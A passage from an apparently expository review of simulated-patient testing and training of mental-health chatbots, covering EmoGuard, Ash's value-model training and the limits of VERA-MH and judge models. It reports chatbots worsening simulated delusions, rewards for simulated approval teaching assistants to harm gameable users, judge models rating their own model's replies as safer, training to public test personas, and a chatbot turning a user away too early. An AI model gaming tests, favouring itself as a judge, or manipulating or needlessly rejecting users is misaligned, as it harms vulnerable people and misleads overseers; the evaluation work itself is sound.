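Developers can also use simulated vulnerable users to make a chatbot safer. Aquilina and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models on their matched conversations, but didn't try it. Qiu and colleagues' EmoAgent tests chatbots on simulated patients, then uses the failures to improve a safeguard.

In the test, GPT-4o played patients with depression, delusions or psychosis who talked to four popular characters on the Character.AI platform. Each patient filled in a clinical questionnaire before and after the conversation. Depression scores got worse in 34% of conversations in one chat style and 45% in the other, and delusion scores got worse in over 90% in both. These rates are hard to interpret because a one-point increase counted as worse. Also, no patients talked to a harmless chatbot for comparison, so the simulated patients might have reported more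 delusions after any conversation.

The safeguard, EmoGuard, is a group of language-model agents that read the conversation every three turns and advise the character on how to reply. When a patient's depression score rises by three points or more, a model looks for the cause in the conversation and adds it to the agents' instructions. The character isn't retrained. In the two settings tested, EmoGuard reduced the share of patients whose depression became significantly worse from 9.4% and 4.2% to zero, even before any updates to the agents' instructions.

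This is weak evidence of a benefit. If each setting had 24 conversations, as in the earlier test, 4.2% is a single conversation. The character with a rate of 9.4% had a rate of 29.2% in the earlier test, also without a safeguard, so the rate varies a lot between runs. Qiu and colleagues tested EmoGuard only on the same kind of simulated patients used to improve it, not on people.

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tested their training method on people. The team is mainly from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash. They used real conversations to train a *value model* that predicts 39 signals of how a user will react to a reply, such as gaining an insight, complaining, or coming back within a week. Each possible reply is scored by a weighted sum of these predictions,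 and the chatbot is trained to prefer high-scoring replies.

Simulated users helped choose the weights. The program took the openings of 1,500 real conversations, had a simulated user continue them, and used another model to predict whether the user would return to the app. Rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95% of the predicted gain from the mix of 26 signals the researchers eventually chose. But it also made the simulated users write 2.4 fewer words per message, which suggests that people would like a chatbot trained this way but confide in it less. Rewarding long messages instead of agreement made the simulated users dwell on their distress.

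One training method produced a chatbot that kept repeating a filler word, yet the predicted rate of returning users rose by 7 points, almost as much as with the best method. The researchers found the fault by reading the simulated conversations. A developer who looked only at the predicted rate might have released this chatbot to people seeking help.

In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, the chosen version raised the share of users who returned after one day by 2.15 percentage points and the share who returned after seven days by 2.60 points. Users also expressed more insight and positive emotion. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure symptoms, and higher return rates could also reflect growing dependence on the chatbot. The test therefore confirms that the training changed how people used Ash, but not that it made them safer or healthier. Ash learned from real users'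 behavior in this training. Rewarding it for a simulated user's approval would be riskier, since that kind of reward taught the assistants in experiments by Williams and colleagues to harm gameable users.

### What a low risk score is worth

None of these simulated users has been matched to real patients' behavior in conversations with chatbots. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge this about their profiles, which they designed to stress chatbots. Doctors in their study found 80% of the simulated messages at least broadly plausible, but plausible messages aren't necessarily typical. Belli and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what to compare such conversations with. Clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people are usually more direct with a chatbot.

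The simulator's own safety training may also make it too mild. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians' ratings of a simulated user's suicide risk differed from the level in its instructions 28% of the time, and in 90% of those cases the clinicians rated the risk lower. Part of this may be deliberate, because some personas were supposed to hide how they felt. But clinicians' ratings of the personas' openness also matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. People who hide their risk are the hardest for a chatbot to recognize, so a test is too easy if it doesn't reliably include them. One simulated user refused to play its role. Others may drift out of their persona and cheer up for no reason, which would make the chatbot look helpful.

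Judge models can miss the same risks as the chatbots they rate. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that judges gave replies from their own model lower risk scores than other judges did. Scores from a Claude judge and a GPT judge correlated at 0.91, but the judge's scores and the doctors' correlated at only 0.49, so agreement between two judge models cannot replace a clinician's opinion.

Tests of this size couldn't establish safety even with a perfect simulator and judge. A chatbot that fails in 1.5% of conversations still has about a 5% chance of completing all 200 VERA-MH conversations without a failure (0.985²⁰⁰). Among 1.2 million people a week, 1.5% is 18,000 people. VERA-MH also starts every conversation afresh, so it can't detect an attachment that grows over months. Its personas are public, so a developer could train a chatbot to do well with them. SIM-VAIL tested the underlying models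 without the filters and memory of the finished products, and these additions could make the products safer or less safe.

These objections matter much less when a test finds a failure. If a chatbot tells a simulated user that self-harm is meaningful, it did produce that reply, and a clinician can judge it without knowing how common such users are. The preceding user messages only need to be ones a person could plausibly have written. Developers can then correct the fault and run the same profiles again.

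Comparisons between chatbots are also more trustworthy than the scores themselves, especially when different methods agree. Claude 4.5 models did best in SIM-VAIL and in Li and colleagues' test, and they were the first to recognize illness in Sterna and colleagues' study, which used a fixed script and human raters.

But the chatbot that reacts to warning signs soonest isn't necessarily the best. Sterna and colleagues criticize Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating the man's experiences as an illness too early, on day 3, and for sending him away. In *Lost in Delusion*, the same model was more dismissive of users' emotions than GPT-5.5, which was just as safe. A chatbot could get a low risk score by referring everyone who is sad to a crisis line, and this would show up only in tests with users who aren't in danger, like the ten in VERA-MH.
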